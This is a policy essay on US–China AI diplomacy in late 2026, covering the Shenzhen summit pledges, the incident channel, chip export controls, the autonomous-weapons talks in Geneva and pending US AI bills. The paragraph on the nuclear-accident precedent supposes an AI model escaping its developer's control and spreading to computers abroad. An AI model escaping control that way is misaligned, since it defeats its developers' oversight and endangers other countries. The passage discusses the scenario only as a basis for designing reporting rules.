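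Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump afterwards told NBC that they both thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could control the technology, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents this as a difference of approach. Trump may not have seen a contradiction between supporting guardrails and opposing global rules, because undefined guardrails place few limits on AI.

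The next day Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second promise is much narrower than the first because it covers only "major" actions, a vague term that might include a single missile strike or only the opening of a war. Human involvement is just as vague, since one officer could in an afternoon approve hundreds of targets suggested by a model.

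China's official account contains neither the guardrails nor the military pledge. The text on the website of the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), has only a general line about preventing AI's security risks and keeping AI "always under human control", which is compatible with what Bessent said but isn't the same promise. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

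The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expected them to discuss tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce. The military pledge would be worth more if they put it in a joint text that defined "major".

### What counts as an incident?

The alert channel has a similar gap. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each government would have to tell the other.

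The 2026 incidents involving Claude Mythos 5 and Hugging Face show how hard it will be to decide what Washington must report to Beijing. Both involved private companies, and neither was an attack by a government. Reporting every such incident would mean telling Beijing about weaknesses in American companies' security, but if Washington had to report only incidents that killed people, it would have had nothing to report all year.

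The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which followed Chernobyl, is a possible precedent for an AI agreement. It requires a government to notify others when an accident may release radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. An AI version could cover any model that escapes its developer's control and reaches computers abroad. But other countries can detect fallout for themselves, whereas the victims of an AI system might not know where it came from, so a government could keep an incident secret.

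A communication channel also helps only if the other side responds. China suspended several military dialogues with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

### Chip controls in the same week

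Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release dated 15 November, announced a rule to stop this workaround. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

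According to the press release, the Treasury wrote the rule at its own direction and the National Security Council's. The Treasury was therefore arranging the dialogue with China while cutting off part of China's computing power. The two policies may be compatible, since the United States and the Soviet Union also held arms talks while restricting trade in technology.

Export controls require the United States to give up some sales but none of its own AI, so they aren't arms control. They do affect what it could offer China in a negotiation. Under Belfield's proposal for an international AI agency, China would accept inspections in return for better access to chips. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own. If that continues,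 permission to buy H200s won't win any concessions from China, and Washington would have to offer its best chips. Bessent also believes China's chip-makers are probably many years behind, in which case that offer might remain attractive for some time. The commentators in Asia Times expect tighter controls to make China more self-sufficient, which would eventually make access to American chips useless as an incentive.

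### Do these measures lead to limits?

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, meant to reduce the chance that an accident or a misunderstanding turns into a war. She thinks it would be a mistake to judge them as arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between them, or include verification or enforcement. Both governments have reason to want to prevent such a war. As early as 2021, an official Chinese paper warned that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation and escalation, and both countries worry about AI systems influencing nuclear decisions.

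Scher and colleagues propose a staged plan for a halt, in which steps like these prepare the way for limits. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel and have begun to talk about testing, but they haven't agreed to give notice of training runs, which the plan also includes.

European history offers some support for working in stages. Thirty-five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to voluntarily give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice period and accepted inspections that a host could not refuse. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors on its soil, accepted many more of them in 1987 under the INF Treaty. In 1990 a further treaty capped the numbers of tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe.

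This sequence doesn't prove that notification led to limits. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, so he might have signed the later treaties anyway. In other cases, stronger measures never followed. The yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention didn't lead to inspections, and the 1972 rules on incidents at sea didn't lead to limits on the American and Soviet navies.

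The Helsinki measure counted troops, which governments could later regulate more strictly. The AI channel has no equivalent count, and governments could use an incident hotline for twenty years without developing one. Notice of training runs above an agreed size would give them a count of computation, and each side's intelligence agencies could check some of the notices.

### Autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. Governments left open whether it will be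 legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The talks take place under the same convention as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which sets a precedent for a binding result. But the convention works by consensus, so any major military power can block a text. American officials have long argued that the existing laws of war are enough and that more accurate weapons might spare civilians. China says it favours a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, but its 2022 definition covers only weapons that nobody can switch off once they have started and that can evolve by themselves, among other criteria. Few armies would want such a weapon, so that ban would barely restrict them.

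Smaller countries have pressed hardest for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Thirty-three Latin American and Caribbean states called in 2023 for urgent negotiations on one. Later that year, a UN resolution led by Austria raised common concerns about an arms race, a lower threshold for going to war, and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. It passed by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India voting against it and China abstaining.

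These countries aren't responding to an undisputed disaster. A 2021 UN report suggested that a drone might have attacked fighters in Libya without an operator's command, but nobody has confirmed it. Drones have killed many people in Ukraine and the Middle East, though usually with a person choosing the target.

### What could Washington promise?

A president can't credibly promise to limit American companies without the legal power to do it. A treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Bills in Congress are therefore a rough guide to what the United States might one day accept.

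Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three US bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
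- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a treaty would need. An evaluator inside OpenAI would do much of what an international inspector would do, and a government that already had the power to slow its companies could offer to do so in exchange for Chinese restraint. But only one Republican supports the draft, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Trump has said he won't allow strong regulation of AI. His administration has produced declarations, partly because it can sign them without Congress.

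### What have the commitments cost?

The table sorts the main commitments by what governments gave up and whether they had seen the harm in question.

| Commitment | Legal force in December 2026 | What governments give up | Harm seen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force; needs at least four more ratifications | Some freedom in public uses of AI; defence is exempt | Yes, from faulty automated decisions |
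| EU AI Act | Binding | Some police uses; developers must test and report frontier models | Yes for discrimination, no for frontier models |
| UN panel and dialogue | None | Nothing | No AI catastrophe |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None | Some secrecy | Near misses |
| US–China military pledge | None; no joint text | Possibly some automated attacks | No |
| Autonomous weapons rules | Undecided | Nothing yet | Disputed |

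Governments have often acted on AI before seeing a catastrophe, but no great power has yet given up a capability it was relying on. The lack of demonstrated harm may be part of the reason, but the main reason American leaders give is the need to stay ahead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Lonergan quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent thinks the lead of American laboratories is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A disaster might not change either man's mind if he thought China would keep developing AI.

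China's leaders talk more about safety and human control, which suits a country that is slightly behind and would like the country ahead to slow down. They also intend to compete, and the latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Lonergan adds that they see AI partly as a danger to the Communist Party's rule. That gives them a reason to control it strictly at home whether or not they fear superintelligence, and it could make Beijing more willing to accept domestic limits than foreign inspectors.

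Most governments other than the United States and China have no frontier model to give up. In the UN they tend to ask for access to the technology, help using it, and protection from its risks, and China appeals to the same wish through its partnerships. They can vote to create panels and start negotiations in Geneva. To slow the largest training runs, they would need agreement from the United States and China or, in a few cases, control over something both countries need, such as Dutch chip-making machines.
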